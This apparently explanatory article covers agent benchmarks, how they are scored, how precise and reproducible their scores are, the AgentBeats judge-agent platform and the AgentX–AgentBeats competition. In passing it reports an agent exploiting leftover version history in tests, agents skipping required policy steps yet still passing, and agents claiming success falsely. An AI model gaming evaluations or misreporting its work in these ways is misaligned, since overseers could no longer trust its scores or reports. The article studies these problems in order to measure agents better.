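# Shared, reproducible benchmarks for AI agents and the competitions that produce them

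## What an agent benchmark is and why it can be a public good

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI agents, together with the software that runs the tasks and scores the results. An agent here means a language model plus the software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running code, querying a database or using a web browser. The tasks are pieces of work, such as fixing a bug in a code repository or rebooking a flight, whereas earlier language model benchmarks consisted mostly of questions with known answers. Developers quote the scores when they release models, and buyers and researchers rely on them to choose which systems to use and which methods to pursue.

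Many groups can use the same benchmark because it consists of files and code. Several projects, including AgentBeats, a platform that packages each benchmark as an agent, aim to make benchmarks that anyone can run, check and extend. How far people can rely on a shared benchmark depends first on what happens between giving the agent an instruction and scoring the result.

### One task from instruction to score

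*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains customer-service tasks set in an online shop and an airline. In one shop task, the agent talks to a second language model playing Mei Davis, a customer who is in debt, sad and very brief. According to that model's instructions, she wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

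The agent under test cannot see those instructions. It gets the shop's written policy, a list of tools for reading and changing the shop's records, and whatever the customer types. To succeed, it must find the order, apply the rule that a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, and work out that returning the bottle is worth $54.04 while the exchanges would save $41.64. It must then tell her both figures and process the return.

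The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on. Here, that means a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, plus the simulated customer. The *harness*, often called a "scaffold", is the software around the model. It gives the model the policy and the tools, then runs each tool call the model writes and returns the result, for at most 30 actions in τ-bench. The model and harness together make up the agent. One complete attempt at the task is a *rollout*, and the record of everything the agent read, wrote and did during it is a *trace*.

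The *grader* decides whether the attempt succeeded. In Mei Davis's case, it is a short program that checks whether the database ends up exactly as it would after the return of that one bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card, and whether the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The score is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. A separate program, the *evaluation harness*, launches the rollouts, stores the traces and adds up the scores.

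Grading the end state lets the agent choose its route and lets the customer phrase things differently on every attempt. But as Yao and colleagues point out, an agent can still score 1 after skipping the customer confirmation that the policy requires before a return. Relying on the agent's own claim of success would be worse. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say in its closing message that the flight is booked, but the outcome that counts is whether the database holds a reservation.

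Coding benchmarks have the same parts. Terminal-Bench, which covers work at the command line, has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each comes with a written instruction, an isolated software container as the environment, a suite of tests as the grader, and a reference solution showing one valid approach. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues that users filed against open-source Python projects. A fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked.

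### Why agents are harder to test than models that answer questions

A question-answering model produces one reply, which a grader compares with a key. An agent may make dozens of decisions before it is graded, and each decision changes what it sees next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two attempts by the same agent at one change to Django, a web framework. The model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word, was set to zero. The two attempts matched for 93 tokens (word fragments), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task. Attempts can diverge even at zero temperature because rounding errors and the way servers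 batch requests differ between runs.

Environments change too. Anthropic found that Claude, its model, gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history that earlier attempts had left behind, so each attempt should start from a clean copy. Testers can't control every change. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, compared coding agents on models hosted by outside providers, they could fix the name of each model but not the build served under that name. Freezing everything also has a drawback, since a frozen environment is tidier than the world in which agents work. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) notes that in existing test environments "simulated pages never fail to load".

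The cost of running an agent varies far more than the cost of getting a single answer from a model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, re-ran published coding agents and found that agents with similar accuracy could differ in cost by almost two orders of magnitude. They also showed that calling a model again after a failure could match much more elaborate designs. A score reported without a price may therefore reflect how many retries somebody paid for. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, lists retries and the growing text that a model must reread among the hidden costs that complicate evaluation. Both depend on the harness as much as on the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put the same job, with the same model at list prices, at $0.08 a run in one harness and $1.86 in another.

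A rollout can fail because of the model, the harness, the environment, the grader or an unclear instruction, which makes it hard to assign credit or blame. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce published research results. Among other faults, the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After staff fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. This account comes from the model's own developer and does not separate the effect of the repairs from that of the new harness, but in either case the original 42% was a poor measure of the model's ability.

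### Standardised, reproducible and comparable

People calling for better benchmarks mix up three properties that a test can have separately. A benchmark is *standardised* if every agent gets the same tasks, tools, limits and grader. It is *reproducible* if other people can rerun the test and get the same result, allowing for noise. Its scores are *comparable* if a difference in score reflects a difference between the agents.

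Terminal-Bench largely standardizes test conditions by providing an official evaluation harness, Harbor, and a reference agent that works with any model. Even when a team uses both exactly as specified, its published score can become impossible to reproduce within a few months if the provider updates the hosted model.

A result can also be reproducible and wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier check that found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Every laboratory that reruns a task with a wrong answer key marks the same correct behaviour as a failure.

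Comparability is the hardest to get, because an agent includes its harness as well as its model. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two open models, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, on the same 500 tasks with two different harnesses. In the harness DeepSWE-preview was trained in, the models scored about the same, at 34.4% and 34.9%. In a minimal harness the researchers wrote, Devstral-2 led by 63.5% to 31.4%. These are averages over ten runs, so luck does not explain the difference between the two results. Each comparison of agents was fair because both models used the same harness, but neither comparison alone would justify a general claim about which model is better.

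### How precise a score is

Suppose an agent passes 60% of the tasks in a benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a large imaginary pool of similar tasks. The score then becomes an estimate of how the agent would do on the whole pool, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. For the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/89) = 0.052, which gives a margin of about 10 points either way. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified it is 0.022, and the margin shrinks to about 4 points. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

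Researchers often make the sample even smaller. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) sensibly divides the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks into 36 for development and 53 for the final test, to guard against tuning to the test. Its starting agent passed 21 of the 36 development tasks, or 58%, and the formula gives a margin of ±16 points.

Comparing two agents needs more care because both scores are uncertain. If two agents each score near 60% on 89 tasks, comparing only their total scores gives a margin of error of about 14 points on the difference. Miller recommends comparing the agents task by task. Agents tend to fail the same tasks, so part of the uncertainty cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin of error falls to about 10 points on 89 tasks, and it would be about 4 points on 500.

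These margins are probably too narrow for many real benchmarks. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but issues from the same software project are not. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but people choose benchmark tasks, often because they are easy to grade, and no formula corrects for that.

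The score from a single run also depends on chance, both in which tasks were chosen and in how the agent happened to perform on them. Repeating every task averages out only the variation in performance. In an example of Miller's, with task difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second attempt at each task cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

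Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran six agents on all of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 rollouts in total. The best and worst scores in a set of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at the typical spread, a researcher needs about 9 runs of each agent to reliably detect a true gain of 2 points, and 36 runs to detect a gain of 1 point. A 2-point gain reported from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 and 0.10 in two runs of the same expense-claim task.

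### One success or success every time

An average pass rate hides a difference that matters to users. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent try several times and keep whatever works. A customer who wants a refund gets one attempt. For the programmer the relevant figure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the shop it is *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on each independent attempt, then

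pass@4 = 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%

pass^4 = 0.8⁴ = 41%

The same agent looks almost perfect by one measure and fails more often than not by the other.

This arithmetic holds for a single task, but a benchmark score averages over tasks of unequal difficulty. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest also has an average pass rate of 80%, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%. Real agents fall between these two cases. In the harness it was trained in, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task were equally hard for it, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues observed 52.9% and 15.5% instead.

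Measuring an agent's reliability therefore requires running each task repeatedly and counting the successes, because a published average isn't enough to calculate reliability. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Eight successes in ten attempts give 70/210, or 33%, for pass^4. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fourth power gives 41%, but this method overstates reliability on average.

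Higher average scores have not brought much more consistency so far. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose a great deal over the period, but consistency across attempts stayed low, even among the newest models. They used only one harness per benchmark, so the same models might be more consistent with a different harness.

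### Benchmarks as a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published benchmark such as τ-bench comes close, because anyone can download its code and tasks, and each download leaves the files intact for everyone else.

A benchmark's files are open to all, but mainly those with money can run the tests enough times to get precise results. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developers of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, capped its spending at $4 per attempt. At that cap, one pass over 500 tasks costs up to $2,000, and the 36 passes needed to detect a 1-point gain cost up to $72,000 for each agent.

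A benchmark also differs from a street light in that it can become less useful as people use it. Once developers train systems on the tasks, or on web pages that discuss the answers, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill, so some benchmark builders keep their test tasks secret. A developer who tunes a system to a public test gets a better score but makes the test less trustworthy for everyone. Tests also become less useful when agents really do improve. Anthropic's guide describes scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 40% to above 80% within a year, which leaves few tasks on which the best agents still differ.

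The economic incentives look weakest for maintenance. Fixing a faulty task means reading traces to find it, working out the correct result and rewriting the grader. One group does all this work, but every user of the benchmark benefits, including competitors, so predictably too little maintenance gets done. Rabanser and colleagues avoided the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench by testing only on the 26 sound ones, which raised accuracy noticeably. Others have since revised τ-bench, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, still found tasks in it that no agent can solve or that have no single correct outcome.

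The problem is smaller inside a company, because the company that pays to maintain a test suite also benefits from it. Anthropic advises giving a test suite a clear owner, and found that it worked best to have a dedicated team run the infrastructure while product teams contribute the tasks. Some public benchmarks begin with a similar private motive. For example, τ-bench came from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. But a company that wants to launch a benchmark may not want to spend years repairing it for other people, and academics probably get more credit for new benchmarks than for corrected ones. Grants can fill part of the gap. Sala's *The Art & Science of Benchmarking Agents* describes one programme, Open Benchmarks Grants, with $3 million to give.

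## The AgentBeats design of one interface for all benchmarks

Before an agent can get a score, someone has to connect it to the benchmark, and often has to start again for the next one. AgentBeats, a platform from a group around Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, is meant to end that repetition. The paper *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea behind it *Agentified Agent Assessment* (AAA). The benchmark itself becomes an agent, the *judge agent*, which sets the tasks and scores the results. It exchanges messages with the agent being tested, the *subject agent*, through open protocols that developers already use to connect agents to one another. The platform's pages call the judge the "green" agent and the subject the "purple" agent.

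### The case against fixed harnesses

The AgentBeats developers argue in their documentation that most benchmarks test a language model inside a harness that the benchmark supplies. Testing another model may only require changing the model name, but an agent with a different design is harder to fit in. Suppose an airline's service agent uses one model to classify each request and hands refunds to a second model. A harness that gives a single model the policy and the tools, then runs its calls in a loop, has no obvious place for that arrangement. The airline's engineers would have to adapt the agent, the harness or both.

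Engineers who adapt an agent to one benchmark would have to adapt it again for the next. AgentBeats' developers give the example of a production agent that may need ten separate adaptations to run on ten benchmarks. Each adaptation also changes the agent being tested, so a version cut down to fit a benchmark may score well or badly for reasons that don't apply to the version customers use. Liu and colleagues trace these problems to the lack of an open assessment interface that works with any agent.

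The complaint about fixed harnesses is fair for someone choosing a finished agent, but less so for someone comparing models. Testing every model in the same harness removes a difference that can decide the result, as it did when Bjarnason and colleagues compared DeepSWE-preview with Devstral-2. AAA scores whole agents, so a gap between two agents' scores may come from the model, the harness or how much money each agent spends per task.

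### What one interface saves

Suppose 20 developers each want to test an agent on the same 10 benchmarks. If they join each pair separately, they need up to 20 × 10 = 200 adaptations. If every agent and every benchmark supports one common interface, they need 20 + 10 = 30. For m benchmarks and n agents the saving is

mn − (m + n) = (m − 1)(n − 1) − 1

which comes to 170 here. With two agents and two benchmarks it is zero, and with a single benchmark the common interface costs one adaptation more than it saves. A standard of this kind therefore pays off only once many people have adopted it, which gives its promoters a good reason to hold a large open competition.

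Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026) built a reasoning benchmark on AgentBeats. In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, they describe the work of integrating one agent as falling from O(n), where it grows with the number of benchmarks, to O(1), where the developer does it once. They consider this the main value of AAA, and concede that a conventional benchmark can handle timeouts and similar faults just as well.

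The figure of 200 is an upper limit, because nobody needs to test a coding agent on flight rebooking, and agents that differ only in their model need no separate adaptation. The 30 remaining pieces of work also differ in effort from the 200 they replace. The best evidence of how much work they take comes from Harbor, which began as the evaluation harness for Terminal-Bench and is now a general framework. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same m + n argument for it. By May 2026 Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks, which make some 1,760 possible pairs. Before considering a working adapter finished, the team compared scores from the original and adapted benchmarks, using the same agent and model, and had a bot, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer check the adapter. The reviews produced more than 10,000 comments on GitHub, the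 code-hosting service, or roughly 125 for each adapter.

That work allowed Shi and colleagues to run 8 models, each in two harnesses, three times on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. The computing cost more than $300,000. A common interface removes the engineering needed for such a study, but researchers still have to pay to run the agents.

### An assessment step by step

AAA uses two protocols that developers use for much more than testing. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) report in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* that Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give agents a standard way to reach tools and data, and that Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents find and communicate with each other. In A2A, a client agent sends a task to a remote agent, which carries it out and returns the result. *From Glue-Code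 to Protocols* (2025) explains that each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of its skills and the kinds of input and output it handles, so that a client can tell what to ask of it.

RDI Foundation's *Tau2 Green Agent* is an example of the AgentBeats design. It is a judge agent for τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that succeeds τ-bench and has tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

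1. The judge agent receives a request with two fields. One lists the participants and the web address of each. The other holds the settings, such as the airline domain and the number of tasks.
2. The judge agent opens an A2A task. For each customer-service problem it creates a simulated customer, then runs a conversation between that customer, the subject agent and the company's tools and database, for at most 200 steps by default.
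3. While this goes on, the judge agent sends out task updates, which serve as a running log.
4. The judge agent checks whether the subject agent solved each problem and returns an *artifact*, the A2A term for a finished output. Here it contains the pass rate, the score on each task and the time taken.

The subject agent needs only an A2A address and the ability to act on what it receives. Its developers can write it in any language and with any framework. According to the AgentBeats developer guide, the artifact must be valid JSON, a common text format for data, but the benchmark's author decides what it contains.

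Assessments that need tools use MCP, but benchmark authors use it in different places. In *WebShop+*, a shopping benchmark from the competition, the judge agent hosts an MCP server that offers the actions search, click and checkout. Every call passes through the judge agent, which can therefore grade how the subject agent shopped as well as what it bought. The judge agent in RDI Foundation's *BrowseComp-Plus Green Agent* hosts no search tool. It sends each question to the subject agent, which does its own retrieval, and grades only the answer. This gives developers more freedom but makes the scores harder to interpret, since one agent may beat another by having a better search engine.

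The developer guide also describes contests among several subject agents, which a conventional harness handles poorly. In its example, two subject agents argue opposite sides of a question. The judge agent alternates their turns and then uses a language model to decide who debated better. The guide recommends leaving heavier work to the subject agent. In a security test, for instance, the subject agent would download the code, look for a vulnerability and send back a short report with the steps to reproduce it. The judge agent would only have to run those steps.

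### From a container image to a leaderboard

AgentBeats combines this exchange of messages with a routine for publishing scores. Each agent's developer packages it as a container image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and registers the image on the AgentBeats site, which gives the agent an identifier. The benchmark's developer also sets up a public GitHub repository to hold the leaderboard.

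According to the AgentBeats tutorial, a developer who wants a score creates a branch of that repository and fills in the file scenario.toml, which lists the identifiers of the judge and subject agents and the settings. Uploading the file starts a run on GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs on GitHub's machines. The run launches both agents' containers in a clean environment and converts the judge agent's artifacts into a JSON results file. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the results file to the repository. The score counts only after the benchmark's author merges the request. GitHub then notifies AgentBeats, which runs a database query over all the accepted files and displays the results as a leaderboard.

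Much of this is good practice that few research groups would set up on their own. The scenario file records the whole configuration, so another team can repeat a run from it. The developer guide requires every agent to start without memory or files from earlier runs. A companion tool, RDI Foundation's *Amber*, compiles descriptions of the containers and their connections into a set-up that people can run elsewhere, and can bundle it for offline use. Participants pay for model calls through their own accounts with providers, so the author of a popular benchmark doesn't have to cover that cost.

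The tutorial supplies a ready-made leaderboard query and tells authors they don't need to read it, but the query deserves attention because it keeps only each agent's run with the highest pass rate. Given the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured between identical runs, an agent entered ten times would typically score one to three points above its own average.

The ready-made query also doesn't account for how many tasks a run contained. The tutorial's sample scenario has three. An agent that solves 60% of tasks has a 0.6³ = 22% chance of passing all three, if they are equally hard and independent. After five such runs, it has a 70% chance of at least one perfect score, which would rank it above an agent that passed 90 tasks out of 100. The "# Tasks" column would not reveal this, because it adds up the tasks from all of an agent's runs and would show 15. If an author follows the instructions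 as printed, agents can therefore improve their rank by running more times. An author can prevent all this by writing a stricter query, which the tutorial explains how to do, or by refusing partial runs.

Benchmark authors have considerable power in this arrangement. They write the judge agent, choose the query and decide which results to merge, and nothing in the tutorial prevents them from entering their own agents. The tutorial presents the merge step as a quality check, and someone does have to reject faulty runs. The repository is public, so outsiders can see which results the author accepted and recompute the ranking from the JSON files, but they would still have to notice that something was wrong.

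The public routine also depends on developers publishing an image of their agent, which a company with a proprietary product may refuse to do. Liu and colleagues identify five operation modes for AgentBeats, intended to make standardised assessment workable under practical constraints on openness, privacy and reproducibility. These constraints conflict. For example, because A2A works over a network, a company can keep its agent on its own servers and expose only an address, which keeps the code private but prevents anyone else from rerunning exactly the agent that earned the score.

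### A scientific-code benchmark built by outsiders

Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), most of them at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, have shown what an elaborate judge agent can do. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* tests whether AI agents can use PETSc, a library of over 6,000 functions for large numerical simulations, as an expert would. None of the researchers co-wrote the AgentBeats paper, so they are independent of the platform's developers, but they had a stake in its competition, where their benchmark won third place in the coding track.

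The judge agent sends the subject agent a problem in plain language, such as simulating a chemical reaction in which some steps happen far faster than others. The description leaves out details an expert would work out, such as which solver to use. The subject agent returns C source code, with details of how to build and run it. The judge agent then calls two tools over MCP, one to compile the code against a real installation of PETSc and one to run it. Here the judge agent uses MCP, whereas in *WebShop+* the subject agent does.

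Code that fails to compile, crashes, mishandles memory or breaks basic rules of the PETSc library scores zero. Code that passes these checks receives marks for numerical accuracy and speed, then for eight aspects of quality, six of which a language model helps to judge. The extra checks are there because a program can print the right answer and still be poor PETSc code. Agents often used an error-handling command that PETSc's developers deprecated in 2022, which an ordinary pass/fail test would not have detected.

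Zhang and colleagues tested agents built on three models, running each agent three times on each of six problems, for a total of 54 runs. Twenty-five runs scored zero. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 39.0 out of 100, the one based on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 38.9, and the one based on GPT-5.2 averaged 32.6. These scores are weak evidence of what a current coding agent could do with PETSc, because the models are not the newest and each run allowed only one attempt, with no chance to read compiler errors and try again.

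The project is mixed evidence for AAA. It shows that a judge agent can manage an environment that is hard to install, so that developers of subject agents never have to work with it directly. But the three subject agents had the same simple design and differed in their model, and a conventional harness already handles that comparison well.

Ni and colleagues ran a test closer to the kind AAA is meant for. They built two differently designed agents on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had one judge agent test both on 203 logic problems. The agent that reasoned step by step in words got 150 right, while the one that translated each problem into a program for a logic solver got 176. Because the model was the same, most of that gain must come from the agent's design. But since Ni and colleagues built both agents themselves, their study doesn't show how easily someone else's agent could be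 connected to the judge. The competition offers better evidence of that, because independent participants contributed its 298 judge agents and 467 subject agents. So does a case study in which Liu and colleagues compared agentified scores for coding agents with published ones.

### What a common interface leaves unsolved

AgentBeats promises on its home page, the *Agent Registry*, that any agent can face any assessment "without code modifications". A2A can guarantee that a message arrives in the right form, but not that the receiver understands it as the sender meant it. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, examined 18 agent protocols and found this gap in most of them, including A2A and MCP. Current protocols will deliver and parse the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield", but they have no built-in way for the receiving agent to ask which Springfield. Developers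 have to handle such matters in prompts and wrapper code, where the extra work is harder to see.

Benchmarks have the same difficulty. The PETSc judge agent requires a particular set of files and settings, while the one for logic problems searches for one of three labels and records a parsing error if it can't find one. A subject agent has to learn each convention from its instructions. A good model will usually follow them correctly, but when it doesn't, the benchmark counts a misunderstanding about format as a failure of ability, unless the judge agent records the two separately, as Ni and colleagues' does. Developers who care about their scores will probably still tune their prompts to each benchmark, so some of the 200 adaptations would remain as prompt text instead of code.

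A similar doubt applies to the AgentBeats documentation's claim that an agentified test "directly reflects production-level performance". Testing an unmodified agent gives better evidence than testing a cut-down one. But each agent must start fresh so that results are reproducible, which removes whatever a working agent has learned about its customers. The customers are also simulated, and the benchmark may supply its own tools.

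The interface also doesn't affect the quality of the tasks. When Ni and colleagues checked their 203 logic problems with a theorem prover, 154 passed unchanged and 10 more passed after automatic repair. The remaining 39 needed human review. Most of those may well have correct labels, since the team estimated that likely label errors made up 1.5% of the set. Still, the two agents were only 26 answers apart, which is fewer than the number of problems that needed review, and the judge agent would have run just as smoothly if many of the labels had been wrong.

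An adapter can break a benchmark that worked before. Gaia2, a benchmark from researchers at Meta, simulates events that happen while the agent is working. Shi and colleagues report that in the Harbor version of all four Gaia2 tasks that reached human review, the adapter never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for. Every attempt ran out of time whatever the agent did, so the scores alone would have made the tasks look very hard.

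Hosted models weaken the claim to reproducibility, because a container cannot freeze a model that runs on a provider's servers. This affects judge agents as well as subject agents. In the τ²-bench judge agent, the simulated customer runs on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini by default. If OpenAI changes the model, subject agents will face a slightly different customer, and their scores will no longer be comparable with earlier ones. If OpenAI retires it, the benchmark author has to choose a new model for the customer and, strictly speaking, start a new leaderboard. The author could watch for drift by periodically rerunning an unchanged reference agent, provided that agent uses a model whose weights the author can download and keep. Running the simulated customer on such a model would be a more thorough remedy, but the author would have to host it.

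Judge agents that rely on language models for grading can also be wrong. To test this, Zhang and colleagues saved the programs from one run and had two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, grade the same code. Across the 12 programs that had passed the initial checks, the scores differed by 1.1 points on average and by 4.5 at most, and neither model consistently gave higher scores. This is reassuring, but only about a third of the total score depends on a language model's opinion, so the disagreement on that part was larger than 1.1 points suggests. The two models may also make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues have not yet compared either model's grades with those of human PETSc experts, but they call this an important next step.

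The same check showed that variation between runs was a much larger source of error than the choice of judge, which changed each agent's total by at most 0.6 points. In the one saved run, the agent based on GPT-5.2 came first with 56.4, ahead of those based on Gemini (45.8) and Claude (42.1), but it came last on the average of three runs. A platform that makes runs easy to launch helps with this problem only if its leaderboards average the runs.

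### Inspect, Harbor and OpenEnv

AgentBeats has several neighbours that also aim to stop people from rebuilding the same test software. They differ in which part they standardise.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations of language models. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a *solver* that produces the answers and a *scorer* that grades them, and Inspect logs the whole run. The solver can be one of Inspect's own agents or an outside product. According to its guide, Inspect supports Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The institute has also put much effort into sandboxes, sealed environments in which an agent can run code without harming anything outside, which matter because it tests models for dangerous abilities. It built its own sandbox plugins after finding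 that existing ones could, for example, run Python safely but not give the agent access to files or the internet.

Harbor standardises each task as a package containing an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. An agent needs only one integration with Harbor, which places it in the environment and runs the tests. A package is easier to inspect than a judge agent because anyone can read the instruction and test files before running anything. A judge agent is better suited to tests that are conversations or games among several agents, since it takes part throughout.

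OpenEnv, a project from Meta and Hugging Face, standardises the environment. A program uses the same few calls to reset any environment, send it an action and read back what changed. Developers use OpenEnv mainly to train agents by reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error over many thousands of attempts.

| Framework | What it standardises | What the agent's developer provides | Who or what decides the score |
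|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBeats | Messages between judge agent and subject agent | An agent that accepts tasks over A2A | The judge agent |
| Inspect | The parts of an evaluation, its sandbox and its log | A solver, or a supported outside agent | A scorer |
| Harbor | The task package | One integration with Harbor | Tests in the package, which may call a language model |
| OpenEnv | The calls that act on an environment | A program that chooses actions | A reward from the environment |

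Inspect, Harbor and AgentBeats govern how a test runs and what it records, but they don't determine how good an agent must be before someone puts it to work. *READY or Not: Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment* (2026) proposes a method for deciding how much human oversight a company's agent needs, and treats all three as the infrastructure for that method. Judgements about reliability, cost and oversight require additional statistics.

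People already combine these frameworks. The software for *READY or Not* runs on Inspect and can load Harbor tasks through an adapter called inspect-harbor, and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) announced a special OpenEnv track in the AgentBeats competition. Such connections save benchmark authors from having to choose one framework. But four frameworks form six pairs, and connecting each pair takes software that someone must write, check against the original scores and maintain.

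## The AgentX–AgentBeats competition of 2025–2026

Berkeley RDI held AgentX–AgentBeats, a public competition on the AgentBeats platform, in two phases. In Phase 1, teams built new benchmarks or improved existing ones and packaged them as judge agents. In Phase 2, teams built subject agents to do well on selected benchmarks. Berkeley RDI promised in its launch notice, *Announcing*, that the resulting benchmarks would be "shared public goods". The competition therefore also tests whether an open contest can produce benchmarks that other people use.

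### Organisers, prizes and tracks

Berkeley RDI ran the contest alongside its online course on agentic AI, which had more than 32,000 learners at launch. It advertised over $1 million in prizes and resources. Much of that was probably not cash, since in January 2026 Berkeley RDI described the total as prizes, cloud credits and API resources (free use of a company's models). The new prizes it announced that month were all credits, worth $42,000 in total. OpenAI offered $10,000, $5,000 and $1,000 to the top three teams in each of the research and finance tracks, and a special track for OpenEnv environments had $10,000 in Hugging Face credits. Credits help teams that pay for their own model calls, but a winning team can't use them to pay someone to repair its benchmark the following year.

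OpenAI, Meta and Hugging Face joined as sponsors in January. Google DeepMind, Sierra and the cloud-computing companies Nebius and Lambda had already run workshops or information sessions for participants. Sierra had a track devoted to τ²-bench. Lambda ran a security track in which participants built attack scenarios in Phase 1, then entered agents that attacked or defended against one another in Phase 2.

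Berkeley RDI recruited Phase 1 judges who had helped write well-known benchmarks, including τ²-bench, Gaia2 and the cybersecurity test CyberGym. Other judges came from Google DeepMind, Meta, Sierra and Lambda. Their experience should help them spot weak benchmarks, but some of them had a stake in the contest. τ²-bench and CyberGym later appeared in Phase 2, and Sierra and Lambda were running tracks. When Berkeley RDI announced the Phase 1 winners in February, it praised the entries for their creativity, rigour and thoughtfulness. A judge can assess creativity by reading a submission, but has to run the grader on solutions already known to be right or wrong to find out whether it works.

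### From three sprints to four

The contest was under way by 12 November 2025, when OUNLP (2025), a university research lab, published a post about taking part. Phase 1 closed on 15 January 2026. For Phase 2, which opened on 23 February, Berkeley RDI planned three sprints with three tracks each:

- research, web and computer use, and games
- agent safety, cybersecurity and software testing, and finance
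- multi-agent evaluation, coding, and healthcare

The plan soon changed. On 8 April Berkeley RDI announced a single deadline for the first two sprints, with the third to start the following week. It awarded the research prizes in the second sprint instead of the first, and the safety and cybersecurity prizes in the third instead of the second. The healthcare track had no benchmark in the final list.

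A fourth sprint, for general-purpose agents, had begun by 6 May, although Berkeley RDI still listed one of the sprint's benchmarks, BrowseComp+, as "coming soon". Later that month it moved the deadline from 24 May to 2 June and added another benchmark, SkillsBench. Teams that finished early therefore had fewer benchmarks to choose from than teams that finished late. These changes make the results harder to interpret as an experiment.

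The dates also don't obviously fit the "five-month open competition" that Liu and colleagues describe. From 12 November to 2 June is 202 days, or more than six and a half months, and the contest may have started earlier. Liu and colleagues may have left out the 39 days between the two phases, which gives 163 days, a little over five months. Or they may have stopped counting in mid-April, around the end of the second sprint, in which case their totals leave out the agents built for the last two sprints. The first explanation seems more likely, because they submitted their paper on 11 June, after the last deadline.

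### Which benchmarks were new

Phase 2 was supposed to test subject agents against the best judge agents from Phase 1. For the final sprint, Berkeley RDI combined the benchmarks from the first three sprints with others, for a total of 17 before it added SkillsBench. Many of these benchmarks were already well known.

| Category | Existing benchmark in a new wrapper | Extension of an existing benchmark | Possibly new |
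|---|---|---|---|
| Games | | Minecraft Benchmark | Build What I Mean |
| Finance | | | OfficeQA |
| Business processes | | Entropic CRMArena | |
| Research | MLE-Bench, Mind2Web 2, BrowseComp+ | | FieldWorkArena |
| Multi-agent evaluation | | | MAizeBargAIn |
| τ²-bench | τ²-bench | | |
| Computer use and web | OSWorld-Verified | | CAR-bench |
| Agent safety | | | Pi-Bench |
| Coding | SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | | NetArena |
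| Cybersecurity | CyberGym | | |

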